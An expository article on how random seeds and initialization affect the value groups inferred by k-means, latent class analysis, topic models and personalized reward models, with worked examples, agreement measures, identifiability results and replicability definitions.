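# How Sensitive Inferred Value Groups Are to the Random Seed and Initialization

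## How value groups are inferred from data, and where chance enters

An inferred value group is a set of people whom an algorithm puts together because their answers, votes or preferences are similar. Social scientists look for such groups in surveys, civic organisations in votes from online consultations, and AI researchers in records of which chatbot responses people prefer. The usual tools are clustering algorithms, latent class analysis, topic models and, more recently, personalized reward models. All of them normally start from random numbers, so a second run on the same data can return different groups.

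Suppose a team surveys 2,000 people about tradition, equality, security and personal freedom, runs a clustering program set to find three groups, and reports traditionalists, egalitarians and libertarians. A colleague runs the same program on the same file but gets three different groups: people who agree with nearly every item, people who disagree with nearly every item, and people in between. Neither made a mistake; the program started from different random numbers the second time and stopped at a different answer. If the colleague's run had come first, the published finding would have described how people fill in questionnaires rather than what they value.

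The difference matters most when someone acts on the groups. Pluralistic alignment is research on AI systems that serve people with different values, and several of its methods require groups. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) gives as examples Group Preference Optimization, which adapts a model to a group's preferences, and MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization, which give priority in training to the worst-off group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes another approach, in which developers cluster the annotators (the people who compare AI responses) and fit a separate reward function to each cluster. The same paper cautions that such methods typically rely on stable, coherent groups. If a new seed merges a minority into a larger group, a rule that protects the worst-off group can no longer protect that minority separately, and the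 minority's preferences count only as part of an average.

### Four methods and their random numbers

A single number, the random seed, determines the sequence of random numbers a program uses, so reusing the seed repeats the run. A different seed usually gives a different initialization, which is the set of values from which fitting starts.

K-means, the most familiar clustering algorithm, takes a table with one row per person and one column per question, and a number of groups, k, chosen by the analyst. It looks for the grouping with the smallest squared error, which is the sum, over all people, of the squared distance between a person's answers and the average answers of their group. As De Amorim (2026) describes in *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++*, the program draws k people at random and uses their answers as starting centres. It then assigns everyone to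 the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the people assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It returns a partition, which assigns every person to a group, and the k centres, which analysts tend to read as typical profiles. Chance enters in the draw of the starting centres. The popular variant k-means++ also draws them at random but favours people far from the centres it already has. The discussion platform Polis uses k-means to sort its participants into opinion groups, although the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* acknowledges that there is no one right way to do this.

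Latent class analysis starts from a similar table but treats the answers as categories. It describes the population as a mixture of K hidden classes. Class k has a share π_k of the population and its own probability for every possible answer to every question, and within a class the answers to different questions are independent. The probability of one person's answers y₁, …, y_J is therefore

P(y₁, …, y_J) = Σ_k π_k × P(y₁ | k) × … × P(y_J | k).

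Fitting means finding the class shares and answer probabilities that make the data as probable as possible. The standard procedure, expectation–maximization (EM), alternates between computing each person's probability of belonging to each class and re-estimating the classes from those probabilities. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, applied the method to nine questions about AI answered by 5,255 US adults and obtained four classes: Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%), Extreme Alarm (29.1%), Moderate Skeptics (17.5%) and AI Ambivalent (10.6%). Chance enters through the starting probabilities, which are drawn at random. In *Item selection by Latent Class-based methods* (2014), for example, the program draws each class share uniformly between 0 and 1, rescales the shares to sum to 1, and draws the answer probabilities in a similar way.

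A topic model takes a chosen number of topics and the words of each text, such as an open-ended survey answer or an essay about what matters in life. Each topic is a probability distribution over words, and each text is a mixture of topics. Fitting favours topics and mixtures that make the observed words probable. One common way of fitting latent Dirichlet allocation, the standard topic model, starts by assigning every word in every text to a random topic. It then revisits the words one at a time and randomly draws a new topic for each, with better odds for topics that are already common in that text and already contain that word often. The output is a word list for each topic and a set of topic shares for each text. A researcher can then group the writers by their largest share.

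Reward models score AI responses by how much people are likely to prefer them, and a personalized reward model has some parameters specific to a person or group. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a compact version, trained on comparisons that each record which of two responses a particular annotator preferred. The model has K reward functions that all annotators share and, for each annotator, K weights that sum to 1. An annotator's reward for a response is the weighted average of the K shared rewards. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood, which means making the recorded choices as probable as possible. Annotators with similar weights can then form a group. When the reward functions are neural networks, chance normally enters through the networks' initial parameters and the order in which training goes through the comparisons. If a clustering algorithm then groups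 the annotators, its random starts are another source of chance.

### Four respondents, two answers

A small example shows how a random start can change the groups. Four respondents answer two value questions, and their scores are (0,0), (0,1), (4,0) and (4,1). When plotted, these scores are the corners of a rectangle four units wide and one unit high. An analyst uses k-means to divide the respondents into two groups. The program picks two of the four respondents at random as starting centres, and each of the six possible pairs is equally likely.

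| Starting centres | Final groups | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) and (4,0) | left / right | 1 |
| (0,0) and (4,1) | left / right | 1 |
| (0,1) and (4,0) | left / right | 1 |
| (0,1) and (4,1) | left / right | 1 |
| (0,0) and (0,1) | top / bottom | 16 |
| (4,0) and (4,1) | top / bottom | 16 |

If the starting centres are (0,0) and (4,0), respondent (0,1) joins (0,0), because its squared distance is 1 from that centre and 17 from the other. Similarly, (4,1) joins (4,0). The centres then move to (0,½) and (4,½), which leaves every respondent at squared distance ¼ from its centre, for a total error of 1. Starting from either diagonal pair gives the same result, because each remaining respondent is at squared distance 1 from one centre and 16 from the other.

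If the algorithm instead starts with centres at (0,0) and (0,1), respondent (4,0) is at squared distance 16 from the first and 17 from the second, and so joins the first. Respondent (4,1) joins the second by the same margin. The centres then move to (2,0) and (2,1). Each respondent is now at squared distance 4 from their own group's centre and 5 from the other, so nobody switches and the algorithm stops with an error of 16.

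The top/bottom split is a local optimum, meaning that no small shift of the two centres improves it, although a far better solution exists. Moving the person at (0,0) into the other group would cut the error from 16 to about 11.3, but k-means never makes that move because it only reassigns people to a nearer centre. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009) analyses this dependence on the starting centres mathematically.

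The usual remedy is to restart the algorithm several times on the same data, each time from a new initialization, and keep the run with the smallest error. Here each run independently has a one-in-three chance of ending in the bad split, so the chance that ten runs all end there is (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. The k-means++ rule also helps. If the first centre is (0,0), the squared distances to the other three respondents are 1, 16 and 17, so the rule picks (0,1) as the second centre with probability 1/34, and a single run ends in the bad split about 3% of the time.

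Which of these protections a user gets depends on the software settings. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, *KMeans* chooses starting centres with k-means++ by default and runs only once. If the user switches to purely random starting centres, it makes ten runs by default. Scikit-learn's version of k-means++ also tries several candidates for each new centre, which lowers the risk further. The single run has been the default since version 1.4, although De Amorim describes repeated restarts as the default.

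Ten restarts are plenty for four respondents but may be too few for real data. For simulated texts with a high level of noise, *Spherical Double K-Means* (2025) reports that a related algorithm stopped at a local optimum in 71% of cases with one start, 23% with five, 9% with ten and none with twenty. If every case had carried the same 71% risk, ten starts would have left about 3%, not 9%, so some cases were presumably much harder than others. De Amorim found that difficulty also varied across 34 real data sets. His stopping rule ends the restarts once a further improvement looks sufficiently unlikely. At its stricter setting, the number of runs ranged from 6 on the easiest data to the maximum of 40 on 14 data sets. Readers therefore can't judge whether ten restarts were enough if a methods section reports only that number.

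The method of drawing starting values also affects the result, separately from the seed. Meilă and Heckerman (1998), in *An Experimental Comparison of Several Clustering and Initialization Methods*, fitted latent class mixtures to artificial data with ten groups, modelled on the reading habits of visitors to a news website. Over five runs, they found an average of 7 ± 1 groups when starting probabilities were drawn without regard to the data, and 10 ± 1 when they were drawn around the overall frequencies in the data. On images of handwritten digits the methods did about equally well, so the size of the effect depends on the data. An analyst who had tried only the first method on the artificial data could have seen several seeds roughly agree on seven groups, which is the wrong number.

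### Measuring agreement between two runs

To compare two partitions, most researchers count pairs of people. Let a be the number of pairs who are together in both partitions, b the number together only in the first, c the number together only in the second, and d the number apart in both, with N = a + b + c + d pairs in all. The Rand index is the share of pairs on which the partitions agree, RI = (a + d)/N. Two unrelated partitions also agree on some pairs by luck, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement to expect from random groups of the same sizes:

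ARI = (RI − E[RI]) / (1 − E[RI]), where E[RI] = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / N².

Identical partitions score 1 and random ones about 0. The four respondents make six pairs. The left/right split puts (0,0) with (0,1) and (4,0) with (4,1); the top/bottom split puts (0,0) with (4,0) and (0,1) with (4,1). No pair is together in both, so a = 0, and b, c and d are each 2. That gives RI = 2/6 = 1/3 and E[RI] = (4 + 16)/36 = 5/9, and hence

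ARI = (1/3 − 5/9) / (1 − 5/9) = −0.5.

Chacón and Rastrojo (2020), in *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size*, proved that no two partitions can score lower, whatever the number of people. Changing only the seed can therefore produce the strongest disagreement possible on this index.

Yin, Musco and colleagues used this measure in *Statistically Rigorous Testing of Clustering Implementations* to check how often results vary in practice. They ran common algorithms 30 times on each of 162 benchmark data sets whose true groups are known, and scored every run against those groups. For k-means with random starting centres, the score varied significantly from run to run on 141 to 153 of the data sets, depending on the software. Their test compares the 30 scores with 30 identical numbers, so these counts show that variation is common but don't measure its size. The variation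 was sometimes large; on a data set of 1984 votes in the US House of Representatives, the ARI of one k-means++ program had a standard deviation of 0.20 across runs.

Groups need to be matched across runs before most comparisons, because the numbers a program gives them are arbitrary. "Group 1" in one run may be "group 3" in the next. Three groups allow six numberings, and ten allow more than 3.6 million. The ARI is unaffected because it counts pairs. For example, scikit-learn's *adjusted_rand_score* returns 1, the maximum score, for the labels 0, 0, 1, 1 against 1, 1, 0, 0, although no label matches. Comparisons of a group's size, average answers, name or reward function do depend on the numbering, so a researcher who skips the matching can mistake renumbering for real change.

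Meilă and Heckerman matched groups by counting how many people fell into each combination of found group and true group, then mapping each found group to the true group that held most of its members. This method can map two found groups to the same true group. An assignment algorithm avoids this by finding the best one-to-one matching. *Bayesian variable selection for latent class analysis using a collapsed Gibbs sampler* (2014) uses one because labels can switch even within a single run of the sampler. Topics and shared reward functions also need matching, because renumbering them changes no prediction.

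### Seed, analysis, sample and null model

To test whether a reported group reappears with a new seed, a researcher keeps the data and all settings fixed and changes only the random numbers. The similarity of the results is called seed stability. Rafe and colleagues refitted their four-class model with 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 random starts and reached exactly the same best likelihood every time. This is good evidence that 50 starts are enough for their data, but it doesn't show how often a single start would have reached that likelihood.

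Analysis choices are a separate source of variation from the seed. In the same four-class study, the statistical criterion that Rafe and colleagues used to compare models kept improving up to seven classes, the most they tried. They chose four because the gains slowed after that and because the five-class model contained a class with only 1.5% of the sample, below their minimum of 5%. Another team could reasonably have chosen a different number of classes, and no amount of restarting would have revealed this. In the four-respondent example, rescaling every question to the same spread, as analysts often do before clustering, turns the rectangle into a square. The left/right and top/bottom splits then have equal error, so which one the analysis returns depends on the seed again.

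Changing the settings can affect the number of clusters much more than changing the seed. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI programs that write up medical consultations, grouped 618 findings about the notes by the similarity of their text. Three seeds gave 17, 20 and 21 clusters, with an average ARI of 0.727 between runs, while 24 combinations of settings gave between 17 and 54 clusters. The comparison is uneven because the study tried far fewer seeds than settings.

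Fixing the seed does not remove the chance involved in who answered the survey. Sampling stability concerns whether the groups persist in another sample from the same population, or in another part of the same sample, while replication means finding them again in newly collected data. *Replicable Clustering* (2023) notes that clustering algorithms can give significantly different solutions on two samples from one population. To measure this, *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (2022) partitions the people in a second data set twice, once using the groups learned from the first data set and once by clustering the second afresh, and compares the two partitions. A single score for this comparison can hide a mixed result, in which one value group reappears and two others do not. *ERICA* (2026) therefore assesses separately which clusters replicate best and which individuals do not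 clearly belong to any cluster.

None of the three tests shows whether the data contain groups at all. To check that, a researcher needs a null model, which is artificial data that resemble the real data but contain no groups. Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026), in *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, generated several such data sets, each with 2,000 artificial respondents and six scores. When the scores were unrelated to one another, k-means gave poorly reproducible groups, with an ARI across starts of 0.33 in one data set and 0.34 in another. When the scores were correlated, as answers to related questions usually are, the ARI was 1.00, even though the data still contained no groups. The correlation had stretched the cloud of respondents lengthwise, and k-means split it in the same place from every start. The comparison is imperfect, because k-means divided the uncorrelated data sets into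 ten and seven clusters and the correlated data into only two. Even so, a perfect score on data without groups shows that seed stability cannot establish that groups exist.

Pinto and colleagues then clustered the answers of 8,360 university students to six scales, most of them measures of anxiety. The ARI across starts was 0.999. One group scored higher than the other on all six scales, and each held about half the students. The silhouette, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the nearest other group, was 0.82 for artificial data with five real groups, just over 0.26 for the correlated data with no groups, and about 0.31 for the students.

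## What theory says about when different starts give different groups

Two runs on the same data can differ for three reasons. One run may have stopped at a poor local optimum and so fit the data worse than the other. Several solutions may fit almost equally well, so that which one a run finds depends on chance differences in the start or the sample. Or the model may not be identifiable, meaning that different parameters give exactly the same predictions and more data of the same kind could not distinguish between them. Restarts fix only the first problem, so an analyst needs to know which one is present.

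### Telling the causes apart

An analyst who keeps every run, instead of only the best one, can usually tell why different starts gave different groups by comparing the runs' fit, predictions and parameter values.

| Cause | Fit across runs | Groups or predictions | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor local optimum | Clearly different | Different | More restarts, better starting values |
| Near tie | Almost equal | Different | A larger sample, or reporting both solutions |
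| Model not identifiable | Equal | The same predictions from different parameters | Another kind of data, or comparing only what the data determine |

For k-means, there is a simple, rough test of whether two solutions are "almost equal". Each respondent's squared distance to the nearest centre in one solution is subtracted from the same respondent's squared distance in the other. If the average difference is small compared with its standard error, a new sample of the same size could easily have reversed the ranking of the two solutions.

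Keeping only the best of many restarts hides other solutions that fit almost as well. With 1,000 restarts per seed, every seed may return the same groups even though a quite different grouping fits only 0.1% worse.

### When k-means starts lead to the same groups

In *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2012), Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg studied which starting centres lead k-means to the same result. Suppose a population contains K well-separated groups and the analyst asks k-means for k groups. If each true group receives at least one starting centre, the centres tend to stay in the groups where they began, because the people nearest to a centre belong to its group. The result then depends on how many centres each group received, and hardly at all on their exact positions.

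When k equals K, there is only one way to give every group a centre, so all starts that do this lead to the same partition. When k is too large, some group must receive two centres, and k-means cuts it in half. With four true groups and five centres, there are four possible results, one for each group that could be cut. If these are equally likely, two runs agree a quarter of the time. If the four groups are also alike in size and spread, the four results fit about equally well, so runs disagree because of a near tie and not because they fail to find the best solution.

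Bubeck and colleagues proved this only for a simple case, with two normally distributed groups on a single scale and unlimited data. In one result for k = 2, the group means are seven standard deviations apart and the smaller group makes up a fifth of the population. If one centre starts within 2.5 standard deviations of each mean, both centres stay that close. For k = 3, their proof requires means 14.5 standard deviations apart. The run then ends with two centres in whichever group started with two, so a starting rule that places the extra centre in each group half the time produces two different partitions.

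These gaps are very wide. With means seven standard deviations apart, a cut at the midpoint misplaces only about one person in 4,300. The student questionnaires that Pinto and colleagues clustered show far less separation, so the argument is a plausible guide for realistic value surveys but not a proof.

The argument also depends on a good start, which random draws often fail to provide. If the program picks four people at random from four equally large groups, the chance of getting one from each is 4!/4⁴, or about 9%. Bubeck and colleagues analysed a more careful rule, which draws extra candidate centres, runs one step of k-means and discards those with few people assigned to them. It then chooses one of the remaining candidates at random and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. They proved that this rule very probably gives every group a centre when the groups are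 normal, well separated and measured on one scale, and k is at least K.

With too few centres the argument fails, because some groups start without one and the centres move between groups. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010), a survey of this theory, gives an example of how unpredictable the outcome is. Three round groups, each with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions, lie at (−5,−7), (−5,7) and (5,7), and the analyst asks for two groups. When the three are equally large, k-means nearly always merges the two at the top. When the top-right group holds 60% of the people and the others 20% each, k-means sometimes merges the two on the left instead.

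Merging two groups raises the average squared error by the squared distance between their centers times the product of their shares, divided by the sum of their shares. With equal groups, merging the left pair gives a total error of about 34.7, against 18.7 for the top pair. With unequal groups, the figures are 21.6 and 17.0. The left merger is still clearly worse, so it is a poor local optimum that restarts would remove. The analyst would then get the same two groups every time, even though the population contains three.

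### Using instability to choose the number of groups

If k-means is stable at the right number of groups and unstable above it, an analyst can use stability to choose k. Von Luxburg describes the general procedure. For each k from 2 up to some maximum, the analyst clusters many altered versions of the data, such as random subsamples, and averages the disagreement between the resulting partitions. The analyst then picks the k with the least disagreement. Disagreement tends to rise with k even in data without groups, so many versions of the procedure correct for this by dividing it by the disagreement found in a null model. She reports that no thorough study had compared the versions, and that in her experience the correction often made no difference.

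Bubeck and colleagues used simulations to test whether the random start helps or harms this procedure. They drew samples of 100 points from three artificial populations: four equal groups, four unequal groups, and ten groups in ten dimensions. For each number of groups k from 2 to 10, they varied only the starting centres, only the sample, or both. With four equal groups, all three versions found the right number. In the two harder populations, disagreement had a clear minimum near the right number when the starts varied, but not when only the sample did. In those cases, the variation between seeds, which users normally try to suppress, helped identify k.

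The test assumes that compact, separated groups exist and estimates only how many there are. It compares values of k starting at 2, so it always selects at least two groups.

### Why a wrong number of groups can be stable

In 2006, Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál had reached a much less favourable conclusion in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*. They considered an ideal algorithm that always finds the best solution, and asked whether its partitions from different samples agree as the samples grow. They proved that the algorithm is stable if one partition of the population is strictly the best for the chosen k, whether or not k is right, and unstable if symmetry makes several partitions equally good. *Stability of K-Means Clustering*, by Rakhlin and Caponnetto, likewise proved that a unique best k-means solution remains stable even when all the data are replaced.

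People spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1 form no groups, yet for every k there is a single best partition, into k equal intervals, so the ideal algorithm is always stable. A second example from Ben-David and colleagues has two real groups, spread evenly over the intervals 0–4 and 12–16. With k = 3, the best partition cuts one interval in half. If each interval holds half the population, cutting either gives the same error, and the result varies from sample to sample. If the upper interval holds slightly more people, cutting it is the unique best solution, and the algorithm is stable even though k is wrong.

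If one interval holds only slightly more people than the other, stability can require a very large sample. Suppose the lower interval holds 49% of the population. Cutting the upper interval then gives an average squared error of 0.823, against 0.843 for cutting the lower one. By a normal approximation, even an ideal algorithm would cut the wrong interval in about 28% of samples of 2,000 people, and in about 10% of samples of 10,000. The theorem guarantees stability as the sample grows, but at the size of most surveys the two cuts are still nearly tied.

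The theorem also explains why Pinto and colleagues found perfect agreement in correlated data without groups. Correlated data form a stretched cloud of points, which has a single best division into two, while a round cloud can be divided equally well in any direction.

The 2006 and 2012 results are compatible because they concern different algorithms and different sources of chance. Ben-David and colleagues assumed perfect optimization and varied the sample, while Bubeck and colleagues studied k-means as people run it and varied the start. Von Luxburg, who worked on both papers, distinguishes jittering from jumping. In jittering, a new sample shifts the boundary between groups a little, so a few people near it change groups. In jumping, a new start can send the algorithm to a different optimum, so whole groups merge or split. An algorithm that optimizes perfectly can jump only when solutions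 tie. Von Luxburg therefore regards its stability at nearly every k as an artefact of assuming perfect optimization, and suspects that jumping matters more in practice.

Restarts, though, bring real k-means closer to the ideal. Keeping the best of many runs suppresses the jumping between solutions that would have revealed a wrong k. Bubeck and colleagues expected this effect, but keeping the best of 50 starts changed their simulation results little. A cautious analyst can examine the single runs when choosing k and use restarts for the final fit.

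### Reward models with interchangeable parameters

Personalized reward models add a cause of disagreement that better optimization cannot remove. In a low-rank reward model, a list of d numbers, e, describes each response. A matrix V with d rows and J columns turns these features into J shared rewards, and person i has J weights, w_i. The predicted reward is

r_i = eᵀ V w_i.

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, describes shared rewards combined with personal weights as the standard structure in this literature. Now take any invertible J × J matrix R, and replace V by VR and every w_i by R⁻¹w_i. The new prediction is

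eᵀ (VR)(R⁻¹w_i) = eᵀ V (RR⁻¹) w_i = eᵀ V w_i.

The two models give every person the same reward for every response, and therefore the same probability for every choice. They have the same likelihood on any data set, so it gives no basis for choosing between them in training.

Suppose the first column of V rewards helpfulness and the second rewards caution. A response scores 3 and 1, and a person with weights 2 and 1 gives it a reward of 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Another run might learn the sum and the difference of these columns. The response then scores 4 and 2, the person's weights become 1.5 and 0.5, and the reward is still 1.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 7. An analyst would name the columns "helpfulness" and "caution" after the first run, but "general quality" and "helpfulness at the expense of caution" after the second. The analyst therefore cannot read single columns of V as values that people hold.

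Groups made by clustering the weights have the same problem. Suppose four people's weights form the rectangle from the four-respondent example, four units wide and one unit high. Multiplying the first column of V by 4, dividing the second by 4, and rescaling the weights the opposite way leaves every prediction unchanged. But the rectangle is now one unit wide and four high, so the best split into two groups changes from left/right to top/bottom. Two runs that differ only in this scaling would therefore predict the same choices for these people but group them differently.

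Extra constraints reduce this freedom but don't always remove it. A common penalty on the sum of squares of V and of the weights leaves only rotations and reflections. These preserve the distances between people, and hence the k-means error of any grouping, but still mix the columns. If the weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, as in the model from *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, R must keep them that way. Suppose there are two shared rewards, f₁ and f₂, and everyone's weight on f₁ is between 0.2 and 0.8. The mixtures 0.8f₁ + 0.2f₂ and 0.2f₁ + 0.8f₂ can then replace f₁ and f₂. Someone with weights 0.8 and 0.2 is a blend of two types in the original model but a pure example of one type in the new one.

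Researchers can avoid these problems by comparing predictions instead of parameters. They can choose a fixed set of prompts and responses, compute each person's predicted rewards, and cluster people by those rewards. Before clustering, they should subtract each person's average reward for each prompt because, as Kang notes, adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not affect choices.

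### How varied the users must be

Even the predictions can be wrong if the users are too alike. Suppose that everyone gives two shared rewards equal weight. Raising the first reward for some response and lowering the second by the same amount then changes nobody's total, so no choice can reveal the error. Kang turns this idea into a condition. Let g be the difference between two candidate versions of the shared rewards for a response, written as a list of J numbers. The average squared change that users would experience is

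E[(wᵀg)²] = E[gᵀGg], where G = E[wwᵀ].

The user-diversity condition requires the average squared change to stay above a fixed positive number for every alternative that has nearly the true personal weights but would recommend a worse response to some users. This means the users' weights must vary in every direction that could change a recommendation. The condition holds if G has full rank, which requires at least J users with linearly independent weights.

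When the condition holds, a simple learner that repeatedly refits the model and acts on its current estimate loses a bounded total amount of reward, however long it runs. When the condition fails, the worst-case loss of every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. The proofs assume a fixed, finite set of users and a clear gap between each user's best and second-best response. This gap is a strong assumption for questions of value, where people may find two answers nearly equal. In a simulation with ten users and ten shared rewards, the losses came early and then nearly stopped, as predicted. Kang ran each setting once, so the simulation doesn't measure seed stability.

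Diversity is enough to make recommendations learnable, but not to let us interpret the columns. If G has full rank, so does R⁻¹G(R⁻¹)ᵀ, the corresponding matrix after the change of parameters. Both versions of the model therefore pass the test, so it cannot distinguish them.

### Whether comparisons can reveal hidden types

So far the model has known which person made each choice. Many preference data sets record only one or a few comparisons per person, or omit the person's identity. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show by a short counterexample what is then lost. Let z be the difference in reward between two responses for half of the population, and let the other half have exactly opposite preferences, with a difference of −z. Under the usual logistic choice model, in which σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is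 the probability of choosing the first response, its overall share is

½σ(z) + ½σ(−z) = ½.

If two equally large camps have exactly opposite preferences, people choose each response in a pair half the time, whether the camps disagree mildly or bitterly. A population of indifferent people produces the same data. If each person makes only one comparison, even data from infinitely many people cannot distinguish these cases. A clustering program may still return groups from such data, but they must come from its starting values or built-in assumptions.

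Asking people to choose among three responses can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose that responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 0 and −2 for half the population, and −2, 0 and 2 for the other half. The first group chooses them with probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%, and the second group reverses the order. Together they choose A 44% of the time, B 12% and C 44%, whereas indifferent people would choose each a third of the time. The low share of B, the compromise response, could also mean that everyone dislikes it, but B would then lose most of its pairwise comparisons, whereas in the divided population it wins half of them.

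Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a theorem from econometrics to show that if rewards are linear in known features, one choice per person among three or more responses is enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences, given infinitely many people. The responses must also vary enough, and which ones a person sees must be unrelated to that person's preferences. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) similarly shows that in the probit model, which assumes normally distributed utilities, best-of-three choices are sufficient and necessary to recover the averages and correlations of the utilities.

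An experiment by Chidambaram and colleagues suggests that training on triples rather than pairs has a modest benefit. They simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per person, and used EM to train one language model for each hidden type. For the two opposed types, the best-matching model predicted choices with 51.5% and 55.0% accuracy after training on pairs, and 58.4% for both after training on triples. For the third type, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on plentiful data with the true types known reached 71% to 77%. Identifiability only guarantees that the types can be recovered from unlimited data, so accuracy can remain well below this level when the data set is finite.

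EM also brings back the dependence on starting values. If all the models began as identical copies with equal shares, every person would belong equally to every type, and exact updates would change all the copies in the same way, so the types would never separate. The researchers used a k-means grouping to break this symmetry. They acknowledge that EM is sensitive to initialization, so a different k-means result could lead to different types even when the data identify the right ones in principle.

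Another approach is to collect several comparisons from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's preferences can be solved for exactly if the comparisons are varied enough and the person's choice probabilities are known. This requires at least as many varied comparisons as the model has parameters, which is unrealistic for a large reward model. A low-rank model needs fewer comparisons from each person because it has only J weights to learn per person once other people's answers have fixed the shared rewards.

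Asking the same person the same question twice reveals something different, namely whether a disagreement lasts. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that a 50/50 split has at least three explanations. Everyone may answer at random, half may firmly prefer each response, or people may have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. Single anonymous answers cannot distinguish these cases. With repeated answers, code the two choices as +1 and −1 and let τ be the variance, across people, of each person's average answer. Then

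τ = 2 × (disagreement between different people − disagreement of people with themselves).

If different people disagree half the time and individuals contradict themselves 20% of the time, τ is 0.6. If individuals also contradict themselves half the time, τ is 0, and there are no lasting differences on that question to cluster. Letting people abstain makes it possible to identify the share who have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested these results only on synthetic data. The formula also assumes that repeated answers are independent, so τ would be too large if respondents remembered their first answer and repeated it.

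Lasting disagreement does not have to come from groups. τ is 1/3 both when people's average answers are spread evenly between −1 and +1 and when people form two camps with averages of about −0.58 and +0.58. Repeated answers to one question can show that people differ consistently, but a researcher needs answers to several questions to learn whether the differences form types or a continuum.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that anonymous comparisons can fail to reveal even the population's average preference. Suppose 60% of people choose response X over Y with probability 90%, and the other 40% do so with probability 1%. X wins about 54% of the comparisons. The reward differences behind these probabilities are about +2.2 and −4.6, so the average difference is about −0.5, which favours Y. If everyone instead chose X with probability 54%, X would win the same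 share of comparisons, but the average would favour X. An algorithm given only the votes cannot detect that the minority in the first population has much stronger preferences.

### Replicable algorithms hold the random numbers fixed

Computer scientists have a formal definition of an algorithm whose results survive a new sample. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, call an algorithm A ρ-reproducible if, for two independent samples S₁ and S₂ from the same population and one string of random numbers r,

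Pr[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ.

They and later researchers call this property "replicable". The definition requires identical outputs, whereas the ARI measures how similar they are. *Replicable Clustering*, by Esfandiari and colleagues, applies the definition to clustering. An algorithm run on two samples with the same random numbers must very probably produce the same partition of all possible respondents, including people in neither sample.

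Replicability depends largely on the shared random numbers. Suppose two surveys estimate the share of people who agree with a statement at 41.8% and 42.4%. An algorithm that reports these estimates directly gives two different outputs. A replicable algorithm can divide the scale into intervals ten points wide, place the grid at random, and report the midpoint of the interval that contains the estimate. If both surveys use the same grid, they report the same number unless a boundary falls between 41.8 and 42.4, which has a 6% probability. This rounding reduces precision, and restoring it requires a larger sample. For estimating a share, Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that the required sample grows in proportion to 1/ρ², so cutting the permitted failure rate ρ from 10% to 1% takes about 100 times as many respondents.

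This guarantee differs from seed stability, where the sample stays the same and the random numbers change. Perfect seed stability would mean that A(S; r₁) = A(S; r₂) for any two seeds. The survey example lacks this stability, because a new seed moves the grid and usually changes the reported number. An algorithm that ignores the data and divides respondents by a randomly drawn rule is perfectly replicable in the formal sense but has no seed stability. Conversely, a program with no random step always returns the same groups from the same file, but may return entirely different ones from a new sample.

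A study that claims formal replicability must therefore publish its random numbers along with its method. *Replicability and stability in learning* (2023) notes that sharing them can be impractical, for example when nobody recorded them, and examines what algorithms can achieve if each run draws its own. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) reports that researchers have found learning tasks that no algorithm can perform replicably unless the two runs share a seed.

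## Topic models run again on the same texts

Some surveys ask people to describe in their own words what worries them or what matters most in life. Researchers with thousands of such answers often use a topic model to find recurring themes, then compare people by theme. The themes they report, such as "family", "fairness" or "national security", depend on how the model sorted the words, and that sorting usually starts at random.

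### How the model sorts words

Researchers often fit latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) by Gibbs sampling, which starts from random topics and redraws them word by word in many passes. When the program redraws the topic of word v in text m, the probability of topic k is proportional to

(n_mk + α) × (n_kv + β) / (n_k + Vβ).

Here n_mk is the number of other words in the text that currently belong to topic k, n_kv is the number of other occurrences of v currently in topic k, n_k is the total number of words in topic k, and V is the vocabulary size. The small constants α and β keep every probability above zero.

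Suppose the word is "freedom", and the rest of the answer has six words in topic A and three in topic B. Each topic holds 2,000 words, including 40 occurrences of "freedom" in A and 90 in B. If α is 0.1 and β is small enough to ignore, the weights are 6.1 × 0.02 = 0.122 for A and 3.1 × 0.045 = 0.140 for B. The program therefore has a 47% chance of picking A and a 53% chance of picking B. The topic it picks becomes slightly more likely for the next occurrence of "freedom".

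These small advantages accumulate, so "freedom" may end up among words about taxes and business in one run and among words about speech and religion in another. If a sampler ran forever, its random start would eventually stop affecting the results, but real runs last a few hundred or a few thousand passes and can stay near one solution throughout.

Analysts usually name the topics after fitting, so the names depend on the run too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of explanations written by language models, named its topics from their most probable words, from words both frequent and distinctive, and from typical texts, all taken from one fitted model. *Clust-LDA* (2018) infers groups of authors together with the topics. It warns that fits from different initializations vary widely, and proposes choosing either the fit with the highest likelihood or the fit whose groups are tightest relative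 to the distances between them. The second method will tend to make the authors look more clearly divided than they do in a typical run.

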